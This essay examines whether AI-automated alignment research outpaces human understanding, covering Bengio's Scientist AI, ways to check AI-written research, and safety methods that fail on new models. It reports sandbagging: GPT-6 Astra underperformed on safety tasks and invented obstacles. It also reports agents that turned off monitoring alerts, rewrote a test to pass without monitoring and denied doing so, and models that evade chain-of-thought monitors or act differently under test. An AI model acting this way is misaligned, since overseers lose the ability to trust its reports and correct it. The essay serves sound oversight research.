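The usual objection to slowing down is that competitors won't. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of any company's lead. Amodei himself opposes a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The American lead over China may be less fragile than this suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, reuse methods that American companies have shown to work, and pick up ideas from blog posts. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to follow. The article concludes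 that limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

This doesn't help a company whose main rival is another American company. Amodei proposes legislation for that case because he doesn't think voluntary commitments are enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the worry about China is manageable. But Amodei also promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why he expects to find out in time. A company that relied on many results its staff couldn't explain would have particular trouble finding out in time.

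### How the Scientist AI is supposed to work

A company that slows down still gets its research from agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing them, at least for some purposes, with a non-agentic predictor called Scientist AI. Agents learn to reach goals, and may learn to deceive people or protect themselves in the process. Scientist AI would learn only to explain the data it receives and estimate how likely statements are to be true.

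It has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference engine uses those theories to work out the probability of an answer to a question.

Suppose researchers ask whether the chatbot in the opening case will accept a correction from a user who is right. (The figures are invented.) The system gives a 30% probability to the theory that the chatbot has learned to consider whether an objection is true, and 70% to the theory that it has learned to contradict anybody who objects. If the chatbot considers objections, it will accept the correction 90% of the time. If it contradicts everybody, it will do so only 10% of the time. The system weights each figure by the probability of its theory:

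0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

So the answer is 34%, and the researchers can see which two theories produced it.

Training would push the system towards the probabilities that follow from its data and starting assumptions under Bayes' rule. It would get no reward for what happened after people read its answers. A prediction can still change events, as when a forecast influences an election, so researchers could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

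In July 2026, Bengio's organisation LawZero published a more detailed design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The design has a Predictor, which assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements in ordinary language, and an Explainer, which suggests statements that might help to answer a question. The Predictor can either give a quick direct estimate or average over the Explainer's suggestions, as in the 34% calculation. If it averages, the system can then show those suggestions to the user.

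Today's language models learn by imitating text, including text in which people flatter, lie or defend their interests. LawZero's new design would instead label most sources as claims by particular people at particular times. If a paper reported that a model is safe, the data would record that certain researchers reported this, and the Predictor would estimate separately whether they were right. Only direct measurements, completed computations, proved statements and hypotheses would appear as plain statements about the world.

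Bengio and his co-authors expect the Scientist AI to help alignment researchers in two main ways. It could act as a guardrail, estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. Researchers could also use it to design and check more capable AI systems, a job Bengio and his co-authors consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. When it offered a theory, people could ask for the reasons behind each step and then the reasons behind those, much as scientists question each other's work in peer review.

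### Whether a predictor lowers the debt

How much a predictor would help depends on what a company asks it for. In the simplest case, a company might ask only for the probability that a new training method is safe, receive the answer 97%, and adopt the method. It would then be relying on an answer without knowing why it was true, which Zittrain calls intellectual debt.

The number could still be very useful. If the Predictor is well calibrated, about three in every hundred methods with that score will be unsafe, and a company can check the calibration on questions whose answers it will soon learn. The Predictor might also handle shared assumptions better than a busy team. Ten favourable papers would enter its data as ten claims, all of which might be explained by a false assumption they share. With the invented figures used earlier, an ideal predictor would put the risk at about 2.5%, while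 the team put it at 0.02%.

But nobody at the company would know why the risk was 2.5%. They could make the method safer to use by asking the Predictor which of a hundred situations would probably make it fail, but they still couldn't work out the hundred-and-first themselves. The Predictor can also be wrong without being deceptive. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power from their safety argument, and they measure safety against what the available evidence supports. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the Predictor may rate it as unlikely.

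A better use of a predictor is to have it state explicit hypotheses. If someone reads that a chatbot has probably learned to contradict everybody, they know what to worry about and how to test it. These hypotheses reduce comprehension debt if people can understand them and the prediction actually depends on them.

Ordinary language helps with understanding but doesn't guarantee it. An explanation may consist of thousands of short statements that each make sense but that nobody can keep in mind at once. It may also need concepts that people don't have. An AI without goals could produce such an explanation as easily as an agent could.

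Whether the prediction rests on the hypotheses depends on how the Predictor reached it. Suppose it directly estimates that the chatbot will accept a correct objection 80% of the time, while averaging over the two theories gives 34%. The direct estimate must reflect something the theories leave out, so a researcher who studied only the theories would misunderstand it. Bengio and his co-authors expect quick estimates to be inconsistent with the average sometimes, so their training would penalise such disagreements. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current language models, which have had no such training, give direct answers that match the average over explanations they have to infer from evidence.

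Even if the two figures match, they may do so for different reasons. Averaging is more transparent, because the answer follows from the stated hypotheses by simple arithmetic. But the 70% and the 10% in the sum are probabilities that the Predictor gives without explanation. A researcher can ask for the reasons behind the 70% and get further hypotheses, each with its own number, but will eventually have to take some numbers on trust. The Explainer may also have missed the right theory. For example, the chatbot may have learned to recognise the wording of benchmark questions, and an average over the other two theories would then mislead even a researcher who read them carefully.

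A company could also use a predictor to mass-produce methods. Ordinary software could generate thousands of variations on a training recipe, and the Predictor could rank them by how likely they were to work. People would then adopt the top-ranked ones without understanding them, as they might with the 1,601 methods from Chen and colleagues' agents, and the backlog would grow in the same way.

Good explanations might help people keep up. If they cut the time needed to absorb a result from half a week to a third of a week, the 20 researchers in the illustrative group could absorb 60 results a week and the backlog would stop growing. But the same explanations might persuade the group to adopt more results. If it adopted 80 a week, the backlog would again grow by 20 a week.

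A predictor without goals has no motive to mislead. That matters a lot, because readers can put more trust in an explanation if the system that wrote it had nothing to gain from their approval. But removing the motive doesn't reduce the number of results or make difficult ones easier to understand.

### Whether a predictor could do the work

A company that gave up agents would also have to compete with companies that hadn't. Bengio and his co-authors accept that others may build powerful agents anyway, and they propose the guardrail partly for that situation. The guardrail might make those agents less dangerous. But it would do little about comprehension debt, because the agents would go on producing research at the same rate, and a finding can be wrong or obscure even if none of the actions behind it were harmful.

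A predictor may also be too weak or too slow to replace agents. The July 2026 design is mostly mathematics, and it describes what the step that sorts claims from facts has to achieve but doesn't include a finished algorithm for it. Under certain assumptions, LawZero's main theorem gives reasons to expect that training would rarely produce a dangerous Predictor, but it doesn't establish whether the Predictor would be as capable as other systems. Careful answers would also take more computation than quick ones. If the Explainer suggests 50 statements, the Predictor has to estimate the probability of each statement and the probability of the answer given each one, or 100 estimates for one question.

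Bengio and colleagues reply that more computing power should make their system both more accurate and safer, because its training has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. They say current AI systems, by contrast, tend to become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. If they are right, a company would have less reason to trade safety against ability. But until someone builds a Predictor that can compete with the best agents, a company that chose one would give up research it can already get from agents.

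The last difficulty is that somebody has to run the experiments that alignment research depends on. Bengio and his co-authors argue that a predictor can at least choose them. In the chatbot example, researchers could distinguish the two theories by testing the chatbot on users who are right, since one theory predicts that it will accept 90% of their corrections and the other only 10%. Rerunning the original benchmark wouldn't distinguish them. A system that can calculate these figures can recommend the better test without having any goals.

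Running the test is harder without agents. Somebody has to write the code, find out why it crashed, notice that half the data are missing and decide whether to start again. Bengio and colleagues would put any necessary goal-seeking into separate software that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking its actions for harm. They acknowledge that their guarantees don't stop anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. For a long experiment, the separate software might have to do much of what an automated researcher does now, and would leave similar amounts of code and logs for people to read. A company could instead have its own staff run the experiments. They would understand their results much better but produce far fewer of them.

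## Whether people can check research they do not understand

A company that leaves its experiments to agents has to check the results. Jan Leike's case for automation assumes that checking a result is easier than finding it. Whether that is true depends on the kind of check, because running a test, reading the argument and judging what the result means require very different amounts of understanding.

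| Kind of check | What the checker has to know | A fault the checker would find in the sycophancy method | A fault the checker could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a test | How to train the model and score it | The 90 came from a lucky run | The user in the benchmark is always wrong |
| Reading the argument | The field's methods and the steps of the reasoning | The explanation conflicts with the reported data | The agent left out an experiment that failed |
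| Judging what the result means | What the result rests on and what else could explain it | The chatbot has learned to contradict everybody | The true explanation is one that nobody has thought of |

### Running a test

Anybody who can run the code can rerun a benchmark. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants alignment researchers to build many more crisp tasks, such as making a model resist jailbreaks. People could give tasks like these even to an AI they didn't trust, because they could measure how well it had done. They would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising and make sense of surprising results. (Mathematicians can go further than anyone else with this kind of check, since a computer can verify a formal proof that no person has followed.)

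The person who runs a test can know very little, provided that whoever chose it knew a lot. In Anthropic's April study, one test let shortcut methods through, and anyone who reran it would have been wrongly reassured every time.

A score is also little help in detecting work an agent could have done but didn't. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on some safety research. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company's researchers had seen the model abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist.

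IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes pairs of coding tasks that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra. The two tasks in each pair had the same technical content and differed only in names, comments and documentation, which presented the work as safety research in one version and capabilities research in the other. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

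OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. But the motive matters little to a team that adopts the results. If Astra reported that a promising defence against sycophancy could not be made to work, anyone who reran its code would see the defence fail again. An unfinished result would not look suspicious either, because Astra left about 84% of the items undone even in the capabilities version.

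The problem became apparent partly because one project that had been stuck for days with Astra moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. People can give the same task to a second model without understanding the research, and doing so takes little effort. But this check works only when the two models fail for different reasons, and leading models share many of their errors.

### Reading the argument

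Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to check AI research by reading it, because the whole argument is on the page and experts nearly always eventually agree on whether a proof is right. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose human solutions nobody has published yet.

The first round, in February 2026, was informal. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said the models had solved perhaps eight of the ten problems and had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models would cite a known theorem as though it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Some of the solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's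 *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

For the second round, in June, the organisers recruited 30 expert referees, who met for two days to grade 39 solutions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). At least two experts read each solution. If all 30 worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time, while the systems had at most 24 hours to solve all ten problems. The referees passed at least one solution for seven of the problems.

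The referees repeatedly found that the solutions handled routine steps in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" and sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claim. Such a proof is especially likely to mislead readers who are not experts, because the detail looks like care and they can't tell which steps were hard.

By October the systems were right more often. First Proof (2026) reports that the best of them, ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Their writing had not improved as much. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for exposition, and only four of Astra's ten had adequate citations. This time a wrong solution could score below zero on correctness, while a blank one scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this rule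 makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. Companies that run automated researchers could copy it. An agent that isn't penalized for wrong results has every reason to submit them, and someone then has to spend a day and a half finding out that a result is wrong.

Readers may also become less careful as the answers improve. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies of people who rely too much on automated advice, with a focus on health care. Wrong advice from a system raised doctors' risk of making a wrong decision by 26%. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and lack of time contributed to over-reliance, while training and personal accountability were among the things that reduced it. The 26% figure doesn't carry over to research, because a doctor glancing at a recommendation is in a different position from a researcher with a long paper.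 But a team with 520 unread results also has a heavy workload, complex tasks and too little time.

Some of the difficulty may come from the prose. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected chats, coding sessions and school essays from 14 models. They counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more effortful reading, such as long strings of nouns ("sycophancy benchmark filter threshold") and verbs for living things applied to lifeless ones, as when a software bug "bites". All nine leading and near-leading models used such verbs and rare word combinations more often than people do in comparable writing. In conversation, most of them also strung more nouns together and put words that belong together farther apart.

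The researchers then machine-translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer, so plainer wording had been available. The researchers suspect that these constructions come partly from training on mathematics and code, which rewards correctness and brevity but not clarity. When they trained a small model with a penalty for length, it came to prefer the shorter of two equivalent phrasings, even for some constructions absent from its training data.

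Clark and colleagues did not time any readers or collect any research papers. Their study gives good reason to suspect that agents' write-ups take extra effort to read, but it does not show how much. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult constructions than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, which is encouraging and suggests that bad prose may be the easiest of these problems to fix.

Even a clear paper may leave out what went wrong. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites work by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in the methods of AI-written research. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would be right about half the time. When the auditors also had records of how the work was done, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The company's team in the opening case might therefore have learned less from a careful reading of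 the agent's write-up than from a look at its logs. But logs are long, and the Princeton-led team spent over a hundred hours on those behind just two papers.

### Judging what a result means

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence about how people find faults in agents' research. The study used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that the input data for a model that works on tables has changed in character since the model was trained.

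An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credit and a further allowance for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent follows the original study without seeing it.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. Yet both would probably have passed a rerun. The agents had supplied code to reproduce every result, and the team found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented data to support a stronger conclusion. (Subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of a task, did misreport results five times, but the agent in charge noticed each time.)

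The problem was the agents' conclusions. In the study of tables, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Even if every experiment was real, correctly coded and honestly reported, the conclusion would not follow. A company that accepted it would stop looking for a detector that might well exist.

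Nguyen and David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, had worked on these questions themselves, so they knew the subject about as well as anyone could. That knowledge may have helped them see the faults, but no less prepared reviewer read the same papers, so the study can't show how much it mattered.

There is some evidence that finding the right objection is not enough. The agents could send their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It objected, much as Nguyen did, that six failed statistics did not establish that nothing would work, and it never accepted a draft in some fifteen rounds of revision. However, it listed the fatal objections alongside many trivial ones, and it mostly recommended a weak rejection where the experts rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats. Somebody who didn't know the subject would have been in much the same position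 as the agents, having the right objection without knowing that it was the one that mattered. Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

AI as Normal Technology acknowledges the limits of its method. The team studied two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also helped write the study, and some of its authors are well known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes in a further run on the tables question. Newer models have since surpassed both, so the study may already understate what agents can do. A better agent would make fewer unjustified leaps, but someone would still have to notice the ones it made.

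Expert judgement is imprecise in any case. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of those the other accepted. A company that asks one well-informed person what an agent's result means might get a different answer from another.

### Planting errors to see who finds them

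One direct way to measure how well reviewers check research is to plant known errors in it and count how many they find. Recently, researchers have mostly tested AI reviewers this way. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Leading models found nearly all the errors in an early version of the test, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting sentences as well as altering them.

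The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. To notice an omission like that, a reviewer has to know what the paper should have contained. The same is true when an agent's report leaves out a failed experiment.

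Pooling the systems may be cheap, at around 30 cents a paper for GPT-5.5, but the company still needs someone who understands the paper to decide which comments are right and which matter. The 11 systems that Litvak ranks made 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 per paper. Many were presumably about the same things, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

AI reviewers can also be fooled. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites one study in which they accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers under the conditions most favourable to the forger, and another in which changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content changed their scores. A team that let AI reviewers decide what to adopt would give its agents a reason to learn persuasive writing.

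Human reviewers have done poorly on planted errors too. Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to several hundred BMJ reviewers, who found about three errors per paper on average. Short training courses hardly helped. These reviewers were volunteers, and someone whose model depended on the result might well read more carefully.

The closest thing to a planted-error test in alignment research seems to be an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which four teams examined a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective. But they were investigating a model, so the exercise is little evidence of how well people read papers. A 2025 proposal is to give alignment researchers faulty AI-written research without telling them where the faults are, and count how many they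 catch. The rationale is that researchers who miss simple flaws are unlikely to catch complicated ones. Nobody appears to have run this test.

On present evidence, people can check research they do not understand if someone who understood the problem decided in advance what would count as success. They can rerun an experiment, score a method on fresh questions or give the same task to a second model. Checking an argument by reading it takes an expert, though the First Proof referees showed that the expert need not have seen the result before. Understanding is hardest to do without when deciding what a result means, because the checker has to know what might be missing. Neither benchmarks nor AI reviewers have yet been a dependable substitute for that knowledge.

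Nobody has measured how much having absorbed the earlier work behind a result helps someone check it. To find out, researchers could take a set of AI-written alignment papers that all build on the same earlier results and plant one fault in some of them. The fault might be a score that doesn't reproduce, a gap in the reasoning, a missing experiment, or a conclusion that relies on a false assumption in the earlier work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviewers in astrophysics and machine learning, is a useful model for the details. It also gives its reviewers a clean copy of every paper, to count false alarms, and plants errors in subtle, clear and blatant versions.

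The reviewers would be, say, 40 alignment researchers. Twenty of them, chosen at random, would study the earlier results for two weeks, until they could predict the outcome of an experiment they had not seen. The other 20 would spend the two weeks on something unrelated. The choice should be random because researchers who already know the earlier work might simply be better researchers. Then everybody would review the same papers against the same deadline. With a third week for the reviewing, this would take 120 weeks of researchers' time, or six weeks from everyone in the illustrative group of 20, which may be why nobody has tried it.

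If the two groups caught about the same number of faults, Leike's view of checking would look much stronger, and a company could reasonably adopt results faster than its staff absorbed them. If the unprepared reviewers did just as well on bad scores but missed most of the false assumptions, the view of Bowkis and colleagues would be better supported, at least for safety assessments. The planted faults would include only those a person had thought of, so the researchers would also have to include some papers whose real errors were discovered only later.

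## When comprehension debt comes due

A team can rely for years on a method it doesn't understand without harm. The lack of understanding becomes a problem when the team has to answer a question that its test scores don't cover. At least five kinds of event can raise such a question.

| Event | Example | What the team can't say |
|---|---|---|
| A team applies an old method to a new kind of model | The company in the opening case uses its sycophancy method on a model that can recognise benchmark questions | Whether the method still works outside the benchmark |
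| Two separately tested methods interact | One method trains a model not to write suspicious reasoning, and a monitor looks for suspicious reasoning | Whether the monitor can still detect anything |
| Something goes wrong and somebody must explain it quickly | A chatbot starts defending wrong advice about drug doses | Which of 40 methods to remove |
| A regulator, auditor or board asks why a model is thought safe | An auditor asks why training against deception should hold up in a week-long task | Anything beyond the benchmark scores |
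| People hand a decision to an AI because they can no longer judge it | An agent chooses between two training recipes that each rest on 50 unread results | Whether the agent chose well |

### Old methods on new models

Anthropic lost very little when one of its agents' methods failed on Claude Sonnet 4, because the company was only trying it out. A company loses more when a method it already relies on gets weaker.

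OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this monitoring works less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Even so, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

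OpenAI knew that its monitor had worked because a model that has to reason in writing leaves a record. So when a new model arrived, the company knew to measure how well the model could control its reasoning. A team that had adopted the same monitor only because of its high detection rate would have had no particular reason to check this.

Tests can also stop working on new models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models may then behave better when they notice a test than when they don't.

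Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found the opposite. They compared how well six models followed warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57–84% of test cases, but in only 5–24% of real ones.

Models' success depended on what they thought the test was measuring. Those that correctly guessed that they should respect warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with only 23% for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real sessions only roughly. Still, a team that knew only that its models could recognize tests would probably have corrected the scores in the wrong direction.

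### Methods that interfere with one another

Researchers usually test safety methods one at a time. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) notes that most evaluations measure each risk separately, or the trade-off between safety and usefulness, so they don't test whether a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to another. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) adds that a single overall score can hide the fact that a defence strengthens one part of safety but leaves another exposed.

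Training against bad behaviour and monitoring for it could interfere in this way. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If the training also penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave the suspicious part out. The monitor would then raise fewer alerts, and the team could easily mistake that for an improvement.

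OpenAI tries not to grade its models' reasoning during training for this reason, but has sometimes graded it by accident. It found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make monitoring less reliable.

A new method can also undermine the evidence for an older one that still works. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they act. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. But OpenAI says these results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. If a later method makes that reasoning less trustworthy, rerunning the study could give the same 0.4% but provide much weaker evidence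 that the training works.

A company with 40 methods has 780 pairs to test. At half an hour of training per pair, roughly what each attempt took in Chen and colleagues' system, agents could test them all in 390 hours of computing. Testing all 9,880 groups of three would take another 4,940 hours. These tests are affordable on small models, but they find only the interactions that somebody has a way to measure. A person who understood the methods could pick out the few pairs most likely to conflict.

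The Boeing 737 Max, which Zittrain discusses as a case of technical debt, shows how a series of sensible fixes can go wrong. Boeing wanted a more efficient aircraft quickly, so it fitted more powerful engines to an existing design, avoiding a full redesign and some expensive recertification. The new engines tended to push the nose up, which could make the aircraft stall, so Boeing added software to push the nose down. It expected pilots to know what to do if the software acted wrongly, for example because of a faulty sensor reading. Two of the aircraft crashed, and the fleet was grounded worldwide.

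Boeing's trouble came from the design of an aircraft, not from unexplained research, but alignment work can follow the same pattern. Each fix created a need for another, until safety depended on people understanding the combination in an emergency. A company might train a model against deception, find that it now follows instructions badly, add a second method to correct that and then add a monitor for side effects. If the company can't explain the first two methods, its staff will have trouble deciding what to do when the monitor raises an alert.

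### Explaining a failure in a hurry

Zittrain uses a 2012 breakdown at the Royal Bank of Scotland as an example of a failure that people had to explain quickly. That summer, the bank applied a routine patch to its transaction-processing software. Millions of customers couldn't withdraw money, make payments or check their balances. One man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't pay his bail. The disruption lasted days while the bank worked out what had gone wrong, reconstructed the damaged data and replayed the transactions in the right order.

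This too was technical debt, in old software that had become hard to change safely. The bank had no warning that this patch would differ from other routine changes, and customers had to wait while its staff worked out how the system behaved. Both problems carry over to comprehension debt. A company with an unexplained training method might wait longer, because there may be no explanation to recover. It might also start investigating later, because people may not notice for months that a chatbot has started to mislead them, whereas the bank's customers noticed at once that their money was missing.

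In October 2026, OpenAI had to explain why two of its agents had weakened the systems that monitor agents for misbehaviour. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes both incidents in detail.

In the first, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from feedback in a Slack channel, and told it not to post anything there. When the monitor stalled, the agent at first decided that this instruction didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and a subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then changed its mind and had the subagent empty the lists of people who received alerts and make it impossible to save any results unless the alerts were off. The monitor kept recording, but nobody got a message. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

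OpenAI discovered the second incident on 6 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A user had asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of one program into another. A different agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor, but Astra softened this instruction when it passed the job to a subagent, asking for monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Astra and the subagent then both took the phrase as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence, so anyone who reran the new test would have seen it pass. When the user asked Astra whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

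Neither incident received OpenAI's highest severity rating, and the company responded quickly by giving the automated reviewer of its agents' coding work specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. But it acknowledged that it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" for what the agents had done. They may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have a tendency to evade it. OpenAI also raised the possibility of "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were just too determined to finish the job.

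These explanations call for different remedies. If the agents didn't understand the purpose of monitoring, clearer instructions might be enough. If they were too determined, they might remove anything that got in their way, including backups and ordinary tests. If they tend to evade monitoring in particular, they may find a route the reviewer hasn't learned to block. OpenAI plans to tell the explanations apart by running paired evaluations, rerunning the agents from the same point to see what else they might have done, and examining the models' internal activity.

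The incidents show what it is like to need an explanation and not have one. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that unread research caused them, so they aren't evidence of harm from comprehension debt. A company with a large comprehension debt would face the same kind of investigation, but some of the training methods it suspected would also be unexplained.

### Questions from outside, and decisions left to AI

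Companies may soon have to answer more questions about why their models are safe. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants independent verification to be one of the principles guiding AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He was responding to a November 2026 letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Inc. Russia reports that the institute also plans to propose voluntary standards covering the transparency of automated research.

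A company that can reproduce its benchmark scores will have no difficulty with a verifier who accepts them. If the verifier asks why the scores should still hold for the next model, the company will have to find an explanation, admit that it has none, or delay its plans. OpenAI may soon make a similar demand of itself. It intends to require a safety case for how it monitors each kind of work its agents do, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short.

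A company that can't answer may be tempted to let an agent draft the answer. According to Inc. Russia's account of the institute's letter, companies will also have to leave review to other AI systems if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, and errors those systems miss could affect later generations of models. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to assemble more and more of the safety assessments, and expect these to drift towards concepts and structures that people don't recognise.

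Deadlines make this more likely. Suppose the illustrative group of 20 researchers must choose between two training recipes that each rest on 50 unread results. At half a person-week per result, the whole group would need two and a half weeks to read all 100. If the decision is due on Friday, somebody will ask an agent which recipe is safer. The agent may well be right, but nobody will be well placed to notice if it is wrong, and the next decision will rest on whichever recipe it chose.

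### Why a quiet record says little

Suppose, for illustration, that a company relies on 40 unexplained methods, each with a 5% chance of failing whenever a new generation of models arrives. The company replaces any method that fails, so it always has 40.

If the methods fail independently, about two fail in each generation, and the chance that none fail is only 13% (0.95^40). The company gets regular warnings, loses a small part of its protection each time, and can learn which kinds of method to distrust.

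Now suppose that all 40 methods rely on one shared condition, such as the model being unable to recognise a test, and that this condition has a 5% chance of failing each generation. No method fails until the condition does, which takes 20 generations on average, and then all 40 fail together. In the long run, the company loses an average of two methods per generation in both cases, but in the second it gets no warning.

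| Generations in a row | Chance of no failures if the methods are independent | Chance of no failures if they share one condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 77% |
| 10 | About 1 in 800 million | 60% |

A few generations without a failure are therefore good evidence against 40 independent 5% risks, but poor evidence that the methods are sound. If the company starts out thinking it equally likely that its methods will never fail and that they share the 5% condition, ten generations without a failure lower the probability of the shared condition only from 50% to 37%. Lowering it to 5% would take 58 such generations, or 29 years at two generations a year.

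The record is also a poor guide to the size of the debt. If all the methods depend on one shared condition, the average wait for a failure is 20 generations whether the company relies on 4 unexplained methods or 400. Real methods probably fall somewhere between all sharing one condition and each having its own. If the 40 methods were in four groups of ten, each group with its own condition, the company would wait about five generations for its first failure and usually lose ten methods at once.

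Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far seven prominent approaches to alignment could fail for the same reasons. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings and having a weak model train a stronger one all fit easily into current training, and they share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour. Learning from human ratings could also fail once models far surpass the people rating them, and the other two could fail after a sudden jump in ability. Approaches that depart further from current practice, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, share fewer of these weaknesses but would cost more to adopt. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by argument, not experiment, and call them exploratory.

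Many safeguards depend on models having to think out loud to do hard things. Transformer reports that much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on this, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, says such monitoring has "no good substitute now".

This condition is weakening gradually, so OpenAI has had a warning that the simple calculation leaves out. The company got it by identifying the condition and measuring it directly. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) did much the same for several companies' models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, and found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. But the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so some could disappear unnoticed. A team that has never asked why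 its methods work won't know which properties to track.

### The case that most of the debt never comes due

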